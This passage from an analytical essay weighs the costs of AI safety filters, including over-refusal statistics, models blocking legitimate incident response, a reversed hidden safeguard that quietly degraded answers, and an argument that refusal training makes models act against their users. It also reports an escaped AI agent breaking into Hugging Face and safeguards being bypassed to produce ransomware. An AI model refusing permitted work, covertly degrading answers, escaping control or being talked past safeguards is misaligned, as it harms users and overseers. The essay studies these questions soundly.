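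Zhang and colleagues report that self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed and has helped improve the company's other classifiers. Self-assessment could let a developer use a narrower safety margin where harm takes many conversations, as in a long hacking campaign, because the developer can suspend the account before the attacker finishes. It offers much less protection if a single answer contains everything a weapons maker needs.

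## Case reports: people whose legitimate work was blocked

A figure such as "under 5% of sessions" counts an interrupted homework question the same as an interrupted investigation of a break-in. In 2026, several people and companies described how a block affected their own work. Most of them work in software or computer security, so their accounts provide little evidence about the effects on biologists, whose requests Anthropic blocked even more broadly.

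### A break-in that commercial models refused to analyse

In July an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agent got in through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread through several groups of servers over a weekend, leaving a log of more than 17,000 events. The security team wanted to use language models to work out from this log what the agent had done and which credentials it had touched.

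The team first tried leading commercial models. The analysis required sending them real attack commands and code, which the providers' safeguards blocked. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work". A fallback from Fable to Opus would therefore have helped little. Many of these blocks were probably false positives, since Anthropic's rules classify log analysis and incident response as benign.

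The team switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, and ran it on Hugging Face's own machines. In *The safety penalty*, written for the security research group Cisco Talos, Bianco (2026) says the switch delayed the response, but neither Bianco nor Hugging Face says by how long. With GLM, the analysis took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model in-house also kept the attacker's data and the credentials in the log inside the company.

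Hugging Face could switch quickly because it works with such models every day. Bianco argues that most organisations could not switch during a crisis and would have to go back to working by hand. A delay of a few hours could let an intruder reach several more servers, though it matters little to someone writing a report.

People drew very different conclusions from the incident. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, quotes David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, as saying there was "no reason to limit American models" on tasks that Chinese models do without difficulty. Hugging Face's own advice was narrower. It told defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines, and added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. (The company's business depends on openly available models, so it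 has an interest in the first part of this advice.)

According to Bianco, the attacker turned out to be an OpenAI system that had escaped from a test with its safeguards deliberately removed. The filters on public services could not have stopped it, and they only affected the people investigating what it had done.

### Everyday security work

Security workers reported milder trouble as soon as Fable 5 came out in June. Rob T. Lee, chief of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, tried it on routine incident response, detection and basic forensics. He told CSO Online that the system sent these tasks to Opus 4.8 (*Anthropic releases Mythos-class Fable 5 model with safeguards for cyber risks*, 2026). This was an early trial, so the only known harm was that a weaker model did the work. CSO Online suggested that the classifiers might be detecting cybersecurity as a topic,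 without distinguishing attack from defence.

In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a developer describes asking Claude Code in November to look for easily fixed security problems in a product. Claude Code found one that needed a one-line change, but the safeguards then stopped the work. The developer finished with GLM 5.3, which demonstrated that the flaw was real, helped fix it and checked the repair.

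The post doesn't include the request that triggered the block, so the block is hard to classify. Fixing a known flaw is benign under Anthropic's rules, but demonstrating that someone could exploit it may count as dual use. A developer can type a one-line fix by hand, but the block could easily have kept this developer from checking that the fix worked. The post mentions an earlier problem of the same kind. When an attack becomes public, Claude won't help the developer find out whether it would work against the product.

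Both Hugging Face and this developer ended up using a model with fewer restrictions, and a count of blocked requests does not measure that. When defenders move their work elsewhere, the original provider loses customers and can no longer watch that work for misuse. Defenders may also keep the other model for next time, as Bianco recommends.

Published complaints are a skewed sample, because people whose work went smoothly have little reason to write about it, and attackers who gave up after a block have even less. A block rate can also mislead. If a company runs 1,000 sessions a year and one is blocked in the middle of a break-in, its block rate is an accurate 0.1%, but that figure doesn't show that the block came during an emergency. Bianco advises security teams to record how often models refuse their requests. If enough teams published the results, outsiders could see how typical the complaints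 are, though the records would still leave out the attacks that the safeguards prevented.

### Hidden limits on AI development

Fable 5 also launched with a safeguard that users could not see. It covered requests to help build advanced language models, such as designing the systems that train them or the chips they run on. Anthropic worried that its models could speed up the development of still more powerful ones. According to the system card passage quoted in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026), the safeguard would make Fable less effective, for example by altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal activations, without notifying the user or falling back to another model.

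Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations sent an average amount of traffic, it would affect roughly 30% or more of their requests. They may well send more than average, in which case the share would be lower.

Willison objected to a model that "silently corrupts its replies". Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, instead argued that the company with the best model should agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while letting everyone else use it for that purpose (Fortune, 2026).

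Anthropic reversed the decision on 10 June, the day after the launch. Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and programmers using the model through their own software would receive a reason for each refusal. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026), adding that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. In a statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic said that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, while an invisible one can be targeted more narrowly.

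Visibility can widen the margin because users learn from each notice whether an attempt worked. Suppose a forbidden request has a 5% chance of getting through each time a user rewords it. A user who sees the notices can keep trying, with a 40% chance of success over ten independent attempts. To bring that back to 5%, the developer would have to cut the chance per attempt to about 0.5%. With the same classifier, that means a stricter cut-off, which also blocks more harmless requests. If the safeguard is hidden, the user gets ten answers and may not know which, if any, is Fable's best work.

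This advantage would probably have shrunk over time, since a determined user could test the answers or compare them with another model's. Hidden false positives are also worse for the people they affect. An engineer comparing two ways to train a model might reject the better one because Fable had quietly written a poor version of it. With a visible fallback, the engineer would at least know to try another tool. Users also can't report mistakes they can't see, so Anthropic would have found it harder to learn whether its false positives really were rare.

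### Checking the person instead of the request

In a trusted-access programme, the developer relaxes the safeguards for people whose identity and work it has checked, so it can treat a penetration tester and a criminal differently even when they send the same request.

Anthropic introduced its Cyber Verification Program with Opus 4.7 in April. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026), a security researcher, describes applying to the program after safeguards blocked a harmless question about git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Anthropic approved the application a few days later and warned that the approval didn't cover things like ransomware, but Opus 4.7 then wrote ransomware for Helton.

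Helton compares the programme to the rules that require banks to identify their customers, learn what normal activity looks like for each one and watch the riskier ones more closely. Such a system depends on checking customers at the start and on noticing when a verified customer misbehaves. This is why Anthropic normally requires members to let it retain their data.

In October the company divided the programme into three tiers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives these conditions:

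| Tier | Work it allows | What applicants must provide | Target wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming flaws | Proof of identity or business registration, a description of the work, secure accounts | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems, developing exploits | Also evidence of a security programme or testing experience, and background checks on staff | Two weeks, but longer at present |
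| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Also proof of authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that the middle tier doesn't allow | None |

An individual has to show a physical passport, driving licence or similar document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says the identity-checking company Persona holds the images of the document and the selfie, and that they are not on Anthropic's systems.

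Individuals can apply only for Defense Access, which doesn't cover a freelance tester whose clients pay for simulated attacks. A new two-person firm without an industry accreditation or similar proof would also have trouble, because it needs a business registration at least a year old, two testers with recognised certificates and evidence of recent work. Security work for clients always needs separate approval. None of the tiers changes the biology safeguards, and the system may block even approved members from doing work their tier allows.

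Anthropic has since relaxed or removed some earlier exclusions. Organisations with an agreement that Anthropic would store none of their data could not join at first, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form. They can now take part for internal work if their exemption covers the Fable or Mythos models. In the support thread *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a user of the programming tool Cursor was told that only its Enterprise customers could apply. Anthropic now accepts applications from users of outside platforms, but each user has to apply through the platform.

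techtipsy considered applying and objected to the wait, to handing over an identity document and to needing approval to protect one's own product. Two days is short for planned work but long in an emergency. The intruder at Hugging Face spread through several groups of servers in one weekend, so a company in that position would need to have joined beforehand. Incident response now falls under the easiest tier to join, but before October the programme covered only some Opus and Sonnet models, and Fable 5 was not among them.

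In its description of the programme, Anthropic doesn't say how many members there are, and it attributes the longer waits for Red Team Access to high demand. The company also chose some organisations to receive its Mythos models directly. CSO Online reports that this group grew from around 50 organisations in April to 150 in early June, which is still a tiny part of the world's security workforce.

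### Whether training against misuse can cause misbehaviour

The complaints so far concern models that do too little. Simeon Campos, who had previously pushed for stronger measures against misuse, thinks that the training behind refusals may also make models behave badly. Writing as simeon_c (2026), in *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident*, Campos argues as follows:

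1. Developers train models to withstand long, skilful attempts to talk them into forbidden tasks. No human being could resist so much pressure.
2. To resist it, a model has to become deeply suspicious of anything that resembles those tasks.
3. When legitimate work comes close to a forbidden subject, the model treats its own user as an enemy and may act against that user's wishes.

Campos wrote the essay after his co-founder, known as Davidad, received what amounted to the reply in the title. The reply echoes the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which a ship's computer refuses an astronaut's order. Campos calls the refusal a direct consequence of the safeguards, but one incident can't establish that. Ordinary over-refusal could produce the same reply without any hostility, since training a model to refuse one prompt also makes it more likely to refuse similar ones. The essay also doesn't compare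 how the model and a version with less of this training handled the same task.

Campos proposes experiments that could provide better evidence. Researchers could write prompts ranging from almost cybersecurity to plainly unrelated to it, and measure how often a model works against its user at each distance from the subject. Campos predicts that the rate will rise steeply near the forbidden subjects. But harder subjects might produce more misbehaviour for other reasons, so the researchers would also need to vary the safeguards.

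In another of the proposals, Campos suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic estimate what share of recent serious cyberattacks used closed models, and remove the cybersecurity safeguards from their models if that share is above half. This proposal is flawed because the share leaves out the attacks that the safeguards prevented. If 60 of 100 attacks used closed models, the share would be 60% whether removing the safeguards would lead to five more attacks or 500.

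Campos now thinks developers should remove most cybersecurity safeguards, including filters that cut an agent off mid-task. For biology, Campos would keep the separate classifiers and drop only the training that changes the model itself. The case for treating filters and training differently depends on which of them causes the trouble, and Campos suspects that filters alone may be enough to make an agent paranoid. Anthropic could test the effect of filters by comparing Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, which have identical weights. To test the effect of training, it would need a second model with less refusal training.

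## Estimating the gap and weighing lost capability against prevented harm

Developers use proxies because they have no quick test for whether a request is harmless, but a slow test may exist. A biologist could spend an hour investigating a single request. That is far too slow for filtering millions of requests, but fast enough for judging a sample of the blocked ones to estimate how many were harmless.

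Companies that fight payment fraud have a similar problem. They usually learn that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it, and nobody disputes a payment that never went through. Sardine, which sells fraud-detection software, recommends combining several imperfect methods, such as reviewing blocked payments by hand, surveying customers and letting a test group through.

### Reviewing blocked requests

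Researchers can bound the gap for neural-network verifiers, although a weak attack makes the gap look larger than it is. When a requirement has no exact definition, developers have to rely on human judgment.

Suppose a filter blocks 10,000 requests, and experts judge 180 of a random sample of 200 blocked requests to be harmless. The filter therefore blocked about 9,000 harmless requests. This estimate will be too low if the experts are suspicious of anything the filter blocked, so they should also review some allowed requests without being told which requests were blocked. The estimate also leaves out requests that people have stopped making because they expect a block.

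A second AI system can do the reviewing, but if it is cautious it can undercount the first system's mistakes. *SIRF* (2026) describes an online platform where a second model re-examines users flagged by a simpler model. The second model released only the users it was very confident about, who made up about 20% of the first model's false positives, so counting only released users would have missed most of the mistakes.

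Evaluators can also go wrong by excluding refusals. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening biological sequences for hazards, Claude Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 76.4% of toxins and 6.6% of harmless sequences. With 100 of each, an evaluator who excluded refusals would be left with about 24 toxins and 93 harmless sequences, and would lose the refused harmless sequences, which are part of the gap. Counting refusals as detections instead of excluding them changed the study's detection rate by about a factor of ten.

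Developers can collect appeals with little effort, but the number depends heavily on how many users bother to appeal, and some appeals may come from attackers. If a filter wrongly blocks 1,000 requests and 3% of the users appeal, the developer receives 30 appeals. If a better filter wrongly blocks only 500 but a new button leads 10% to appeal, the developer receives 50, even though the errors have halved.

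### Letting some blocked cases through

The most direct method is to switch the check off for a random sample. Manapat's *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models* explains how the payments company Stripe does this. In its invented example, a model scores 100,000 out of a million payments as risky enough to block. Stripe lets a random 5% through and waits to see what happens. Of the 5,000 released payments, 1,000 turn out to be legitimate and 4,000 fraudulent.

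Each released payment represents 20 that the model would have blocked, so without these releases, the model would block about 20,000 legitimate payments and 80,000 fraudulent ones. Stripe can observe all the lower-scoring payments, of which 890,000 are legitimate and 10,000 are fraudulent. The model therefore blocks about 2.2% of legitimate payments and catches 89% of fraud.

Stripe can make this cheaper by releasing more borderline payments and almost none with the highest fraud scores. A released payment that had a 1% chance of release then counts as 100 payments in the estimate. Manapat compares the cost to a monthly budget for deliberately allowing fraud.

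No one would want a budget like that for biological weapons. A developer could remove the check only for vetted users, but their requests may differ from other people's. The developer can also test a new filter on real traffic without letting it block anything. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new Anthropic classifier flagged 0.05% of traffic in such a test, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. False positives can't outnumber flags, so the new classifier would wrongly block at most 0.05% of that traffic. The flag rate doesn't show how many harmful requests the classifier missed.

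An average over all traffic can also hide a large gap for specialists. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the earlier system wrongly flagged 1.5% of chemistry questions from MMLU, a general exam for language models, but 26% of the much harder chemistry questions from GPQA. Larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, so at least part of the gap came from the classifier's limited ability.

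### When to block

Suppose that blocking a harmless request costs B, allowing a harmful one costs H, and a request has probability p of being harmful. Blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − p)B, and allowing it has an expected cost of pH. Blocking is better when pH is greater than (1 − p)B, which means

p > B / (B + H).

If B is 1 and H is 10,000, the developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being harmful. Near that threshold, the filter stops about 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. (The limit C in Bengio and colleagues' guardrail is a threshold of this kind.)

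The threshold applies to each group of requests that the filter can distinguish. Suppose 1 in 5,000 biology requests is harmful, and a filter that can detect only the subject should block them all. A better filter can separate the tenth that concern virology, where 1 in 500 is harmful, from the rest, which are everyday health questions where 1 in a million is harmful. It should block only the virology requests. B and H haven't changed, but the gap is about 90% smaller.

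The table shows how the threshold changes under different assumptions:

| Situation | B | H | Block if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 |
| H is probably 100, but has a 10% chance of being 1,000,000 | 1 | 100,090 on average | 1 in 100,091 |
| A weaker model answers instead, and is useless to attackers | 0.2 | 10,000 | 1 in 50,001 |
| The weaker model gives attackers 80% of the help | 0.2 | 2,000 | 1 in 10,001 |
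| 90% of attackers get the same help from another model | 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 |

In the second row, the developer should use the average value of H, assuming that uncertainty about H is unrelated to whether the request is harmful. The most likely value, 100, would give a threshold of about 1 in 100. Including the unlikely catastrophe in the average makes the rule almost 1,000 times as strict. A developer who kept imagining worse catastrophes could justify blocking everything, so the estimate of H needs to be based on some evidence.

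A fallback can justify a wider block because it lowers B, but attackers get the fallback too. In the fourth row, it preserves 80% of the value for both kinds of user, and the threshold returns to its original level.

The last row matters most when attackers have alternatives. If all of them could get the same help elsewhere, blocking them would prevent no harm. After Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic proposed scoring such bypasses partly by how much more they let the user do than existing tools, including weaker AI models. Blocked defenders can also use other models, which lowers B, though they lose time by switching.

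A filter can apply this rule only if its scores match real probabilities, which is hard to check at such low thresholds. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests of some type are harmful, reviewers would have to examine about 30,000 of them and find none harmful.

### How caution accumulates

Several checks that each look reasonable can together block a lot of harmless requests. If five independent checks each wrongly block 2% of harmless requests, and any one of them can stop a request, together they block 1 − 0.98⁵, or 9.6%. If they all make exactly the same mistakes, the total stays at 2%.

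Long tasks have the same problem. If a check had a 0.1% chance of wrongly blocking an agent at each step, and the chances were independent, it would stop 9.5% of harmless 100-step tasks. To keep that to 1%, a developer would need a rate of about 0.01% per step.

Blocking only the requests that every check flags, as in the earlier two-stage example, reduces wrongful blocks but also lowers the detection rate. *Optimal Reserve Price for Online Ads Trading Based on Inventory Identification* (2017) gives the example of ten stages that each catch 95% of targets and wrongly flag 52% of non-targets. Together they wrongly flag about 0.14% of non-targets but catch only 60% of targets.

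Caution can also compound when several people each add a safety margin. Suppose a biologist overstates the chance of harm tenfold to be safe, a policy team overstates its severity tenfold, and an engineer then makes the threshold ten times as strict. The filter ends up 1,000 times as strict as the best estimates would justify. They could avoid this by giving their best estimates with their uncertainty and adding one margin at the end.

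### Releasing early with a broad block

Anthropic mainly defends its broad biology block by arguing that waiting for a precise filter would have delayed Fable 5 for everyone by "weeks or months". Compared with holding the model back, the broad block left biologists no worse off, because they wouldn't have had Fable 5 in either case, and it gave everyone else the model sooner.

Suppose biology accounts for 5% of the model's value and a precise filter takes eight weeks to build. Releasing the model with a broad filter provides 95% of its value during those weeks, while waiting provides none. Early release is better unless the harm that gets through in that time outweighs the benefit. A withheld model can't be misused, so the developer still has to estimate how many harmful requests the broad filter will miss, including those on subjects other than biology.

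The argument is much weaker when the alternative is releasing the model with a somewhat narrower filter. With that filter, biologists would have gained something at launch, and the developer would have to show that the added risk was too great. Anthropic hasn't published the miss rates needed to make that comparison.

The argument also applies only while the precise filter is unfinished. People with everyday health questions waited about two months, and professional biologists have waited much longer. After an early release, most customers have what they want, so the developer has less commercial pressure to finish the work for the remaining 5%. Anthropic has tried to reduce the harm from this delay with a Life Sciences Verification Program, which it says gives professionals access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology safeguards.

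### Precaution when a risk can't be ruled out

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) defends an earlier precaution on different grounds. Under the company's policy, a model needs AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 could do this, but it applied the protections because the model did clearly better than its predecessor on relevant tests and the company could not rule out the need for them.

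The company had in effect replaced "this model needs the protections" with "we cannot show that it doesn't". The second condition is easier to establish, but it also covers models that would have been safe without the protections.

"Cannot rule out" could describe a 1% chance or a 60% chance, and these give different thresholds for blocking. If H would be 10,000 for a model that can give real help, and there is a 10% chance that Opus 4 can, the expected H falls to 1,000 and the threshold rises to about 1 in 1,000. A 1% chance would raise it to about 1 in 100. The precaution is easier to justify if the block is narrow. The first ASL-3 classifiers covered only biological weapons, and vetted users could get exemptions. Anthropic called false positives inevitable but expected them to affect little traffic, and planned to estimate their rate with slower checks on stored conversations.

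The company also wanted practice before the protections became essential. That reason looks stronger in hindsight, because Anthropic judged a year later that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon.

Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it found that Opus 4 didn't need them. But it also said that determining a model's status takes longer the closer the model is to the threshold, so a provisional measure could easily last for the model's whole life. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, was unsure how the company distinguished a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was only treating as if it had. To keep the precaution provisional, a developer could state in advance what evidence would end it and when it will next decide whether to keep it.

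### Costs beyond the blocked user

The calculation can be badly wrong if B counts only the user's inconvenience. When commercial models refused to analyse the break-in at Hugging Face, the delay could have harmed the company's customers as well as its security team. If B for an urgent request is 100 instead of 1, the threshold rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 100.

Blocks on medical research may also harm patients. Anthropic reports that its protein designers sped up parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5, and that nine of 14 targets yielded strong candidates. Drugs still need laboratory work and trials. If design takes six months of a ten-year programme, a tenfold speed-up would save a little over five months, or 4.5% of the total. That could matter a lot to patients with a fatal disease, though the loss from a block is only the blocked model's advantage over the best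 alternative.

Competition can make safeguards hard to keep. Suppose two developers offer equally capable models. If only one blocks dangerous requests, attackers use the other, and the first developer's safeguards burden its users without preventing any harm. If both block dangerous requests, attackers can't use either model. Each developer may therefore have good reason to drop its safeguards when the other does, even if both would prefer that neither did. Anthropic has called for regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers, which could help, though it wouldn't affect models that people have already downloaded.

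A strict filter can also make a developer too confident. If a developer believes that its filter stops 99% of harmful requests but it stops only 90%, ten times as many get through as expected. In the biology tests described earlier, some filters blocked routine research more often than requests with concealed hazards, so a developer could mistake frequent blocks for evidence that its filter works. It might then release a more dangerous model or neglect other defences because it overestimates the filter's protection.

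### Rules and case-by-case judgment

Legal scholars have long debated when a crude rule is better than individual judgment. A speed limit of 55 miles per hour is a rule, while an instruction to drive safely is a standard, which someone must interpret in each case. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes the two by whether officials decide what the law requires before people act or afterwards. A rule takes more work to write but less to apply, so it has an advantage when similar cases arise often. If a rule costs $1 million to write and each individual judgment costs $5, the rule becomes cheaper after 200,000 cases.

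By that measure, a service that handles millions of requests should usually rely on rules. Those rules can still be detailed. Kaplow treats a law's level of detail as a separate question from whether it is a rule or a standard. Anthropic's August rewrite made its biology rules more detailed without turning them into standards.

*Rules and the Rule of Law* (Schauer, 1991) gives a different reason to accept a rule that is sometimes wrong. A minimum driving age of 16 keeps some responsible 15-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless 17-year-olds drive. An ideal judge could do better by assessing each driver, but real judges make mistakes too. Schauer argues that we should compare the rule's errors with those that actual decision-makers would make without it, weighing each error by the damage it does.

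Suppose 1,000 requests concern a dangerous subject and 10 of them are harmful. A complete ban wrongly blocks 990 requests. A language model that judges requests individually wrongly blocks 50 and misses one harmful request. If each wrongly blocked request counts as a loss of 1 (B = 1) and each missed harmful request as a loss of H, the total loss is 990 under the ban and 50 + H under the model. The ban is therefore better if H is above 940, even though it makes far more errors. If attackers learn to talk the model into allowing half of the harmful requests, that threshold falls to 188.

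The comparison favours judgment when mistakes are minor or reversible, or when attackers can't easily influence the judge. It also shifts towards judgment as judges improve. A model that missed one harmful request in 1,000 and wrongly blocked the same number of requests would be better than the ban unless H was above 94,000.

Schauer also describes a compromise in which officials follow a rule unless they have a very strong reason not to. They check each case quickly for anything that clearly calls for an exception, rather than reconsidering it from the beginning. Trusted access works in a similar way, with exceptions for vetted users.

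Schauer adds that it matters who can make exceptions. A police officer might sincerely believe that an unauthorised wiretap would do good in a particular case, but many people would still not want individual officers to make that decision. A chatbot that can waive a ban whenever a user gives a persuasive reason is in a similar position, and attackers can invent reasons. An exception is safer if it depends on something attackers would find hard to fake, such as a verified employer, but that excludes people like the freelance security tester in the previous section.
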